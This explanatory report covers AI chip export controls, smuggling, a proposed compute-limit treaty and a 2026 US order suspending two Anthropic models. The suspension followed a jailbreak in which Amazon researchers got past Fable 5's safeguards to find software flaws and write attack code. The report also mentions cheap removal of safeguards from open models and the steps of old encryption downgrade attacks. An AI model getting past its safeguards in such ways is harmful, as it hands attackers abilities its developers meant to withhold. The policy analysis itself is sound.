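The H20 could do less than a sixth as much arithmetic per second as an H100, but it could read its memory about 20% faster. This made it poor for training but good for running finished models, because a chip generating an answer often spends more time fetching weights from memory than calculating. The US government closed this gap in April 2025 by requiring an export licence for the H20. By then China had imported almost $18 billion worth, with combined computing power equal to about 220,000 H100s, according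 to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

The United States then loosened its rules. It lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, after which China restricted imports of the chip. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100 and is more than six times as powerful as the H20. The decision was not based on any finding that such chips had become less dangerous.

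The chip threshold was clear and easy to check. Nvidia knew exactly which chips it could export, and officials had only a handful of products to examine. Yet officials took about a year to respond to the A800 and H800, and the H20 was on sale for about as long before they restricted it. They struggled because the number they regulated measured only part of what made a chip useful. A limit on training compute has the same weakness, because it doesn't count the computing power a model uses after training.

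A fixed chip threshold also becomes stricter as products improve, as the 40-bit limit did. The B30A, proposed for China, is a cut-down version of a newer Nvidia design. IFP, a Washington think tank, calculated that it would be more than 12 times as powerful as the H20 and more than 18 times over the thresholds. To meet them, Nvidia would have to remove nearly everything that made the new design worth buying.

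Nvidia has also tried to limit what customers could do with chips they already owned. In February 2021 it released a graphics card that halved its speed when it detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so that more cards would go to gamers. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally published a test version of its software that removed the limit. Miners recovered much of the lost speed on later cards, and by May 2022 one mining company was offering a program that restored all of it on most models. The limit depended partly on software, and miners could earn money by defeating it. The H800's slower links, by contrast, are part of the product as Nvidia ships it, and no comparable download made them as fast as the H100's.

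### Smuggling and its scale

Many Chinese buyers wanted better chips than the rules allowed, and some got them through companies in other countries. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought into China the computing power of 660,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total computing power and 3% of the world's.

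The estimate combines two methods. Indictments and news investigations together allege that buyers diverted nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents (units of computing power equal to one H100), and the first method adjusts this total for false allegations and undiscovered cases. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the amount each sells. The medians roughly agree, at about 530,000 for the first method and 700,000 for the second. However, the first depends on a guess that investigators detect about a quarter of the smuggling. The true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, which accounts for much of the estimate's wide range.

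Other evidence points to large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Epoch AI found that Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. It estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, although the number could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

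Physical bulk has been less of an obstacle to smuggling than supporters of chip controls might have hoped. Epoch AI's estimate represents about 466,000 physical chips, which at eight to a server would fill some 58,000 machines weighing about 130 kilograms each. Smugglers can hide such shipments among ordinary trade because the chips are legal in most countries and only the final destination makes the shipments illegal. In the largest case, prosecutors accuse several people linked to the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment through another company, though the indictment specifies only $510 million that reached China.

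Smuggled chips still differ from copied software because each one must be made in a factory and smuggled into China separately. Nobody could recall a copy of PGP, but an investigator who finds a smuggling company can stop its future orders and trace its past ones.

### Megaspeed and the December hearings

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how hard it is to find out where chips have gone. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites, but Nvidia's checks of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000. The gap of about 50,000 does not prove smuggling, since some of the processors might have been in storage or in transit, but a working register of chips would have required the company to account for them.

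According to a joint statement from the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company in person. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation, which is still open. The government has also charged 17 people in six other chip-smuggling investigations.

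House lawmakers questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on December 1, 2026, and he appeared at a public Senate hearing two days later. Lawmakers asked about smuggling and about his personal relationship with Megaspeed's former chief executive. In the private session, he said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to the committees' count reported in PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026).

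In the Senate, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In his written testimony, he said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips and argued that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). How much the government had told Nvidia is in dispute. A Republican senator has demanded the letters that the Commerce Department sent the company (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). The Senate committee also authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

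The letters matter because much of export law depends on what a seller knew. A chip maker that profits from each sale has little reason to look hard for evidence against a large customer. An encryption vendor knew whether its own product complied, but Nvidia may not know where its chips are a year after selling them.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could use restricted Nvidia chips without smuggling them, because a data centre in Malaysia could legally buy the chips and rent them to a company in Beijing over the internet. Lawmakers knew about this well before the government acted. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* describes the Remote Access Security Act, which members of both parties had introduced by 2024 and which would have brought such rentals under export law.

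Nobody knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, a range too wide to guide policy. Even the lower figure is about as large as Epoch AI's middle estimate for all the chips smuggled into China.

The Commerce Department restricted these rentals from November 19, 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires a supplier to get a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The rule also covers a data centre that takes on such customers after buying its chips. Data centres that already had such customers need a licence by February 17, 2027, to keep serving them without risking future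 restrictions. Online shops and social media companies may still use the chips to recommend products and posts.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. It exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as a combined processing performance of 12 million, or about 758 H100 chips at 15,824 each. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, so 758 H800s would have needed about five months. A developer willing to wait could therefore train a model of that size under the rule, but not one that needs 50,000 chips. The rule counts linked data centres together, which makes it harder to split a large job among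 several small sites. A company could still rent chips from unconnected sites to run finished models, since separate copies of a model need to exchange little data.

The same rule formally repealed the Biden administration's January 2025 control on exports of some AI models' weights, a control that nobody had ever enforced. The government was concentrating on the equipment, which is easier to track than a file of weights.

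The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases but would expect to need a year or longer if it lost all its overseas computing power. Its rival Z.ai had hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of 2026 but may have to wait until early 2027 or later. American companies' measures against distillation had already delayed the model.

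These forecasts come from unnamed people, and data centres can still apply for licences. But the forecasts are plausible, and if they are right, the gap between Chinese and American models could grow substantially. If Moonshot released models every twelve months instead of every six, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. That would add three months to its average lag, even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) suggests that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind their competitors.

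### Did the controls slow China?

Opponents of the controls argue that they gave China a reason to build its own chips and deprived American companies of a large market. Huang told the Senate that the United States is best served when the world's AI runs on American technology. A Chinese customer who uses Nvidia's chips also uses its software, and has less reason to help Huawei improve. China restricted the H20 after Washington had allowed its sale, which suggests that Beijing saw an advantage in pushing its companies towards domestic chips.

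But China set up a national fund for chip self-sufficiency in 2014, so the 2022 controls cannot explain all of its later investment. The results also remain small. In 2024 Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its main AI chip, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million processors to China, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one.

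Limits on chips probably pushed Chinese developers to use them more efficiently, as DeepSeek's work with the H800 shows, though those developers might have found some of the same methods anyway because efficiency saves money. Moonshot reportedly expects that losing access to overseas data centres would double the time between its models, which suggests that Chinese chips cannot yet replace American ones.

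The controls therefore seem to have made Chinese computing power scarcer and more expensive, and to have encouraged China to depend less on American suppliers. The first effect appears larger so far, though nobody can observe how China's industry would have developed without the controls. The balance could change if China learns to make enough high-speed memory.

Even effective export controls would not enforce a fixed ceiling. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates of China's computing power, about 2.7 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents, the first of which includes rented chips. A fiftieth of the lower estimate would be enough for a three-week training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Export controls can keep China behind an advancing frontier, but keeping it below a fixed ceiling would require controlling how it uses the chips it already has.

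### Checking where chips are

A first step would be to require chips to report their location. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require this for exported AI chips. In one design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long this takes. No signal can travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a chip exported to Malaysia had not been moved to mainland China, which is more than 1,500 kilometres away.

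A location check that times a chip's reply can confirm that the chip is nearby, but a slow reply might come from a distant chip or a poor connection. An owner could also disconnect the chip, although inspectors could at least investigate an unexplained silence. The method works only if the secret key stays inside the chip. Otherwise, a smuggler could leave a device in Malaysia that answers for it. Chinese officials have also said they fear that American chips contain hidden controls.

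Nvidia has developed a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which its chief executive, Jensen Huang, says helps to detect smuggling. Customers can decline to use it, so it would miss the ones who most need checking. Location checks would also not address chip rental, because rented chips stay where they are supposed to be.

Scher and colleagues consider remote checks immature and note that owners could refuse to install new software on existing chips. They cite an estimate that on-chip monitoring secure enough to resist secret cheating by a government would take two to five years to develop. They conclude that inspectors would have to visit in person until then.

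### A treaty on training compute

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. They have drafted a treaty, led by the United States and China, to prevent anyone from building it. They would prefer to limit what a system can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit training compute instead:

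- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal. This is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill, and DeepSeek-V3 would have exceeded it.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who check that the code uses only permitted methods.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no approval.
- Further training of models that existed before the treaty may not exceed 10²³ FLOP.

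To enforce these limits, each country would have to move every group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s into a declared site within 120 days. It would register the chips' types, quantities and serial numbers, update the register every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, which would stop owners from reporting working chips as broken and using them elsewhere.

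Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. At realistic speeds, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A developer who stayed below the registration limit could therefore reach the illegal level, but only very slowly.

Small groups of chips would be the hardest to police. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers and use about as much power as sixteen homes. Scher and colleagues say groups this small would probably be hard to find, though they are more confident about large sites. To find the small groups, they would rely on sales records, interviews with technicians, and rewards and protection for whistleblowers. A secret government project would be harder to rule out than a company's, because the government could undermine its own search for chips.

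The treaty would also do little to prevent dangerous uses of models that people can already download. Removing the safeguards from the small models that O'Brien and colleagues tested took about 10¹⁹ operations, a thousandth of the level at which monitoring would start. The treaty is a way to stop people from building much stronger models, and it would have to come into force before those models existed.

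### The shrinking cluster

Better algorithms would steadily weaken the 16-chip limit. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, which is close to earlier research's estimate that it halves every eight months. Inspectors would have to count ever smaller groups of chips to keep the same ability out of reach.

| Years after the treaty starts | Smallest group inspectors must count (H100s) | Time for 16 H100s to match the original 10²⁴ run |
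|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 2 years |
| 1 | 5.3 | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.8 | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 0.6 | 4 weeks |

In about two and a half years, the limit would have to cover a single H100. Soon afterwards it would reach powerful home computers, which Scher and colleagues think governments may be unable to monitor and should not monitor in any case. A single discovery could also shorten this timeline by years. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2.

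A higher ceiling would give inspectors more time. If the forbidden ability needed a site with 100,000 chips today, the requirement would take a little over four years to fall to 1,000 at the same rate of progress. That is the size at which Scher and colleagues become unsure that intelligence agencies could find the site. Inspecting data centres could therefore enforce a limit near today's frontier for several years, without searches of offices and homes.

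To make a low limit last for decades, the treaty would also ban research that makes AI training more efficient. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, and inspectors could interview them. That assumption was more reasonable in 2025 than it is now, because AI systems do a growing share of AI research. The treaty would let people keep running existing models, so a government would have to monitor what those models were working on as well as what the researchers were doing.

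The treaty needs both the United States and China because Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. By early December 2026, neither government had publicly accepted a limit on training compute or agreed to let the other inspect its chips. A general promise to keep AI safe or under human control would not require a compute limit or inspections. An enforceable agreement would need at least a numerical limit on compute, a list of sites and a right to visit them.

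Scher and colleagues point to the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, as a precedent for a numerical cap. The treaty also shows how long verification can take to negotiate. The two countries argued for years over how to measure the size of an explosion, and the treaty did not enter into force until 1990, after they had agreed to allow measurements at each other's test sites. At the rate of progress in the table, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of about 43 million during a 16-year delay.

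## Enforcement through access to hosted models

Controls on chips work slowly and mostly affect models that nobody has trained yet. A government can act much faster against a model that runs only on its owner's servers, because it can order the owner to cut off customers. The United States first used export controls this way on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to all foreign nationals. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone by the end of that evening. The department lifted its order eighteen days later, and the models came back with the same underlying abilities.

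### The order and the shutdown

Anthropic had released the two models on June 9. They had the same weights, but Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and repairing software flaws before attackers exploit them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that it had set Fable's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

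Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Amazon told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else. The officials urged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those made by Anthropic's rivals.

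At least five other companies contacted the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that at 1 p.m. officials gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that they would not describe. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. Customers lost access at about 10 p.m.

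Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes the kind of letter Lutnick probably used. Commerce regularly sends private letters telling individual exporters that they need a licence, usually for chips or chip-making equipment going to particular Chinese customers. It had never before used such a letter to cover every foreigner.

Anthropic switched the models off for Americans too because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It was already blocking users in adversary countries, which is easier because an internet connection or payment card gives some clue to a customer's location. Those clues do little to distinguish a Canadian engineer in Seattle from an American colleague. When a business builds its own product on a model, Anthropic may not know who the users are. The R Street Institute, a free-market think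 tank, objected that the order depended on a means of compliance that did not exist.

The order must also have stopped a large number of the engineers who build the models from using their own company's best ones. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that up to 70% of the technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born, and conclude that a ban on foreign nationals locks out most of their engineers. That overstates the number, because many foreign-born engineers have become citizens.

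### A small finding and a larger fear

Lutnick wrote that the models might end up with military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials were already uneasy about this. Earlier in the spring, they had approved Anthropic's list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, that would get an earlier version of Mythos. Anthropic later told them that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic quickly cut off the company's access when the government asked.

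The NSA was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable's release. A group linked to China had also reportedly gained access to Mythos and might distil it. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautions that this claim came from a single source and that, according to Anthropic, officials never raised the matter. Amazon's discovery therefore looks more like the trigger for the order than the whole reason for it.

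Anthropic disputed that the discovery was serious. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws as minor, already known and easy for other public models to find. When Anthropic later tested this, three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration of an attack, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's older and weaker models. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

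A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness". According to the source, the company could have avoided the order if it had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. Sources close to Anthropic said that the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand and that nobody had objected.

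Anthropic's evidence about this jailbreak is strong, because it named the models it had tested and anyone with the Amazon report could check the result. But a jailbreak shows only the minimum that an attacker can get from a model. Fable had the same weights as Mythos, so a better jailbreak might have given the public the abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. Testers had searched for thousands of hours without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, but Anthropic thought that someone would probably find one eventually.

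The two sides were largely arguing about different things. Officials worried about what Mythos could do if its safeguards failed, and Anthropic answered by showing how little the Amazon researchers had obtained from Fable. Hoefer relates this to two approaches to control. A government can ask whether a model adds much to what an adversary could already do with other tools, or it can restrict any model with a sensitive ability, even if other tools offer the same ability.

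Restricting a model only for abilities that other models lack keeps controls rare and avoids punishing one company for an ability its competitors also sell. But officials then need to know what every other model in the world can do, and they may act too late, since nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. Restricting every model that has a sensitive ability is easier to administer, but it would cover nearly every leading model. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not a threat because they did not pass the bar Mythos had set. That is a reasonable basis for treating Mythos differently, but by the same standard, a jailbreak that yielded only what weaker models could do is poor evidence for an emergency order.

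Officials reportedly also wanted safeguards that nobody could get past, which many security experts believe no developer knows how to build. If the government had insisted on them, Anthropic would have been right that the same standard would stop nearly every release by every leading developer.

### The partial return and the conditions

Lutnick began to relax the order on June 26. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a second letter that let certain trusted partners, American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, use Mythos 5. The letter also covered the foreign employees of these partners and of Anthropic, but it did not mention Fable.

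| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| June 12 to 26 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 to 30 | No customers | Approved American organisations |
| From July 1 | The public, with a stricter filter | Approved American organisations, with talks on adding more |

Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. Officials apparently trusted a list of known users more than Fable's filters. They also stopped sorting individuals by nationality, so a foreign engineer could use Mythos if an approved organisation employed them. Officials can check a list of organisations before anyone gets access, which they could not do for the hundreds of millions of people who could use Fable.

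Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, under conditions described in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, assign staff to help them, and supply computing power for joint research.

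The main technical change was a new filter, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. But the owner of a hosted model can see the failed attempts and close the account. Anthropic also says the few answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need.

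The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws, so the change did little to keep that information from users. It made more sense as a way to keep people from testing the limits of the stronger model.

To avoid another such argument, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for rating jailbreaks. The draft scale has four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn the result into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon finding would presumably rate low on the first. A shared scale would help officials and companies discuss the same facts, but a government that wanted to restrict any sensitive ability could still reject the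 rating.

### The answer from abroad

Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and advertised that companies anywhere could download it and run it on their own machines. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model based on Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen. Sakana, a Japanese developer, promoted its Fugu Ultra model as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser regard all three announcements as responses to the American order.

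The advertising may have been a response, but in at least the first two cases the models cannot have been, because nobody trains and tests a competitive model in a day or two. The order changed customers' reasons for choosing these models more than it changed which models were available. GLM-5.2 was also several months behind the best American models at hacking, so it did not replace what Anthropic had withdrawn.

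For many foreign customers, reliability probably mattered more than the difference in ability. A hospital or bank that builds a service on a hosted model must now consider that the US government might cut off its access in an evening. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed its own AI. Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged its customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they could control the AI they relied on.

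### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary reviews

President Trump had signed an executive order on June 2 that set up a gentler procedure. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) instructs agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability, which the director of the NSA uses to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they can choose together with officials.

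The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. If the partners had exclusive access for two weeks, the public would wait about six weeks in total, roughly a third of the four months by which open-weight models trailed closed ones in early 2026.

The agencies had 60 days to design this framework, but the administration acted before they finished. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on June 25 that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios, it was the first time the government had asked an American company to limit a model before its launch. Lutnick had also spoken to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to make sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

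OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 the next day for about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Altman told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer". In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI said it planned a general release "in the coming weeks" and argued that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including defenders.

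The government had some reason to treat GPT-5.6 like Mythos. On one hacking benchmark, its strongest version was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing only about a third as much text. It also found flaws in the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers and some components of an attack, though it did not build a complete attack by itself.

OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary and contrasted it with Anthropic's position, according to Fortune (2026). It is hard to know how free the choice was. Anthropic's best public model was still offline when OpenAI agreed, so OpenAI could see what might happen if it refused. But a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the June 12 order, so fear of a similar order cannot be the only explanation.

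### Licensing without a licensing law

One person familiar with the Anthropic case told Axios that it amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime", since no company would want to cross the White House. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the June 2 order "voluntary in form" but notes that it creates classified benchmarks and a period of government review before release. Hoefer worries that each decision about one company becomes a precedent, and that the precedents eventually work like a rule the public never had a chance to comment on.

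The administration says it has created no such requirement. The June 2 order states that nothing in its section on new models authorises mandatory licensing or clearance before release. A source told Axios that officials had intervened over GPT-5.6 because it had "Mythos-like" ability, and that they were not becoming stricter with the industry in general.

That answer is accurate about the executive order but incomplete. The clause limits only what that section authorises, so Commerce can still use its separate export powers, as it did ten days later. An official also told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration, which is hard to distinguish from a clearance requirement. A developer can decline the voluntary review but then risks receiving a letter like Anthropic's.

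Anthropic wants Congress to create a government power to block dangerous releases, through a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical evidence. It complained that officials had given it 90 minutes, no written account of the threat and no published standard to meet.

The review framework has not provided a public standard either. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that officials met their August 1 deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin using it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking for publication, and that the large companies had seen the rules while most open-source developers had not. The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News'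 *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

It makes sense to keep the tests secret, because detailed hacking tasks might help attackers and a developer could train a model to do well or badly on tests it had seen. Those reasons do not apply to the rules about who should submit a model, how long a review may take, or how to challenge a decision. Currently, a developer has to ask the NSA whether its model is over the threshold.

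The framework would also exempt lower-cost "open" models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, August 2026). This spares small developers a burden, and most cheap models are probably much less capable than Mythos. But price is an unreliable guide to capability, and review before release is most valuable for open-weight models because nobody can withdraw them afterwards.

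As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law to replace these arrangements, though the MONITOR Act would legally require approval before release. The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had ended, but Anthropic's commitments to the government extended to its later models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to all users on November 9. Organisations that want Mythos 5.2 for cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply through the company's verification programmes.

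### What the off switch can control

Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide less than five hours after Lutnick's letter arrived. It could also bring one back for a few approved users, and restore the other to everyone after changing its filter. With Fable, it had begun keeping customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks after they happened. The maker of an encryption program could do none of this once customers had their copies.

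But the order did not change what the models could do. If someone had already stolen the weights, the stolen copy would have kept working. Restricting access can be suitable when the fear is that foreign spies will use a model, because the danger then depends on the user. It does not address the main concern behind the proposed ban on superintelligence, which is that a system might be dangerous in anyone's hands, including its developer's.

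Nationality was also a poor guide to who was dangerous. The order shut out defenders in Canada and Britain, but if Anthropic had kept the models available to Americans, a foreign intelligence service could still have used an American's account. Anthropic had already accused Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts, so determined users would probably have tried to evade a nationality check too.

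A company could check passports, as banks do with new customers, but it would need to build the system before an emergency. Checks on organisations are more practical for a product with a few hundred customers, and they can cover the purpose of the work as well as the user's identity. They still depend on judging each organisation well, as the dispute over the South Korean company showed.

Shutting off access to hosted models also works on only one company at a time. GPT-5.5 remained available throughout the June shutdown, and a letter from the Commerce Department could not have stopped people in São Paulo or Shanghai from running GLM-5.2 on their own computers.

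Shutting off access often would make this form of enforcement less effective, because each shutdown gives customers another reason to prefer models that run on their own machines. Many will accept the risk while the best hosted models are clearly better, and a short pause to repair a safeguard may not drive them away. A permanent limit enforced by shutting off access would be much harder to sustain, since customers would have months to find a substitute.

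## What deliberate weakening costs security

The June 2026 order briefly took Anthropic's best models away from people who used them to protect computer systems, and its critics compared it with the export limits on encryption. Those limits did harm for decades. In 2015 and 2016, researchers broke secure connections to major websites by exploiting weak encryption options that the export rules had introduced about twenty years earlier. In 2023, others showed that a cipher protecting radio links to pipelines and railways had less than half of its advertised key length. A capability ceiling would not usually expose AI users to attack like this, because a model that lacks a skill does not give an attacker a way in. Weakened encryption is a better comparison for the dangers of hidden access and remote shut-off switches.

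### Old options on new websites

Netscape designed SSL, the web's main security protocol (later versions are called TLS), while the export rules were in force. An American server had to work with both full-strength and export browsers, so at the start of each connection the browser and server chose a method they both supported. The options included "export-grade" methods, with a 40-bit key for the messages and a 512-bit key for the exchange that set it up. The exchange key is longer because an attacker can break it without trying every value. With RSA, the usual method, the attacker only has to find the two prime numbers whose product is a published 512-bit number.

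The government dropped the key-length rule in January 2000, but many servers kept the weak encryption methods. Removing them might have cut off customers with old software, and the methods seemed harmless because modern browsers no longer requested them.

*Attack of the week* (2015) explains how an attack called FREAK got around this. It worked against Apple's Safari browser and many Android phones:

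1. The browser asks for a strong connection.
2. An attacker who controls part of the network between browser and server changes the request to ask for export-grade encryption.
3. The server replies with a 512-bit key, signed to show that it is genuine.
4. Because of a programming error, the browser accepts the weak key although it never asked for one.
5. The attacker finds the two primes, decrypts the secret that the browser sends, and can then read or alter the rest of the connection.

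In 1999 a team of researchers needed several months to factor a number of this size. By 2015 Nadia Heninger of the University of Pennsylvania could do it on rented computers in about seven and a half hours, for $104. A widely used server program made one export key when it started and reused it until someone restarted it, so an attacker who paid once to factor that key could open every vulnerable connection they intercepted in the meantime. Scans found the export option on 36.7% of 14 million websites with certificates that browsers trust. The NSA had wanted foreigners to have weak keys, but its own site offered the export option, as did those of the White House and the US tax service.

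Two months later, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) described a similar attack, Logjam, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*. It targeted Diffie-Hellman, another way of agreeing a key. The slowest part of the attack depends only on a large prime number, and many servers use the same prime. The researchers did that part once, in about a week, for the most common 512-bit prime. They could then break a connection in about a minute on 80% of the servers that offered the export option. All modern browsers were vulnerable because the flaw was in the protocol itself.

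The DROWN attack of 2016 worked even when the browser accepted only strong methods. Some servers still supported a 1995 version of SSL and used the same private key for old and new connections. An attacker could record a few hundred modern connections, send altered pieces of them to the server through the old version, and learn from its replies. The old version's export methods kept only 40 bits of each key secret, so the attacker could test each reply against all 2⁴⁰ possibilities. A company whose website had dropped the old version could still be at risk if its mail server supported that version and used the same private key.

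*The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century* compares the three attacks by the share of popular sites that were vulnerable. The table also gives the vulnerable share of all sites with trusted certificates.

| Attack | Popular sites | All trusted sites | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK, March 2015 | 10% | 36.7% | $104 and 7.5 hours for each server key |
| Logjam, May 2015 | 8% | 3.4% | A week of computing for a shared prime, then a minute for each connection |
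| DROWN, March 2016 | 25% | 22% | $440 and under 8 hours to decrypt about one connection in 900 |

On most of the servers vulnerable to DROWN, a further bug cut the work to less than a minute on one PC.

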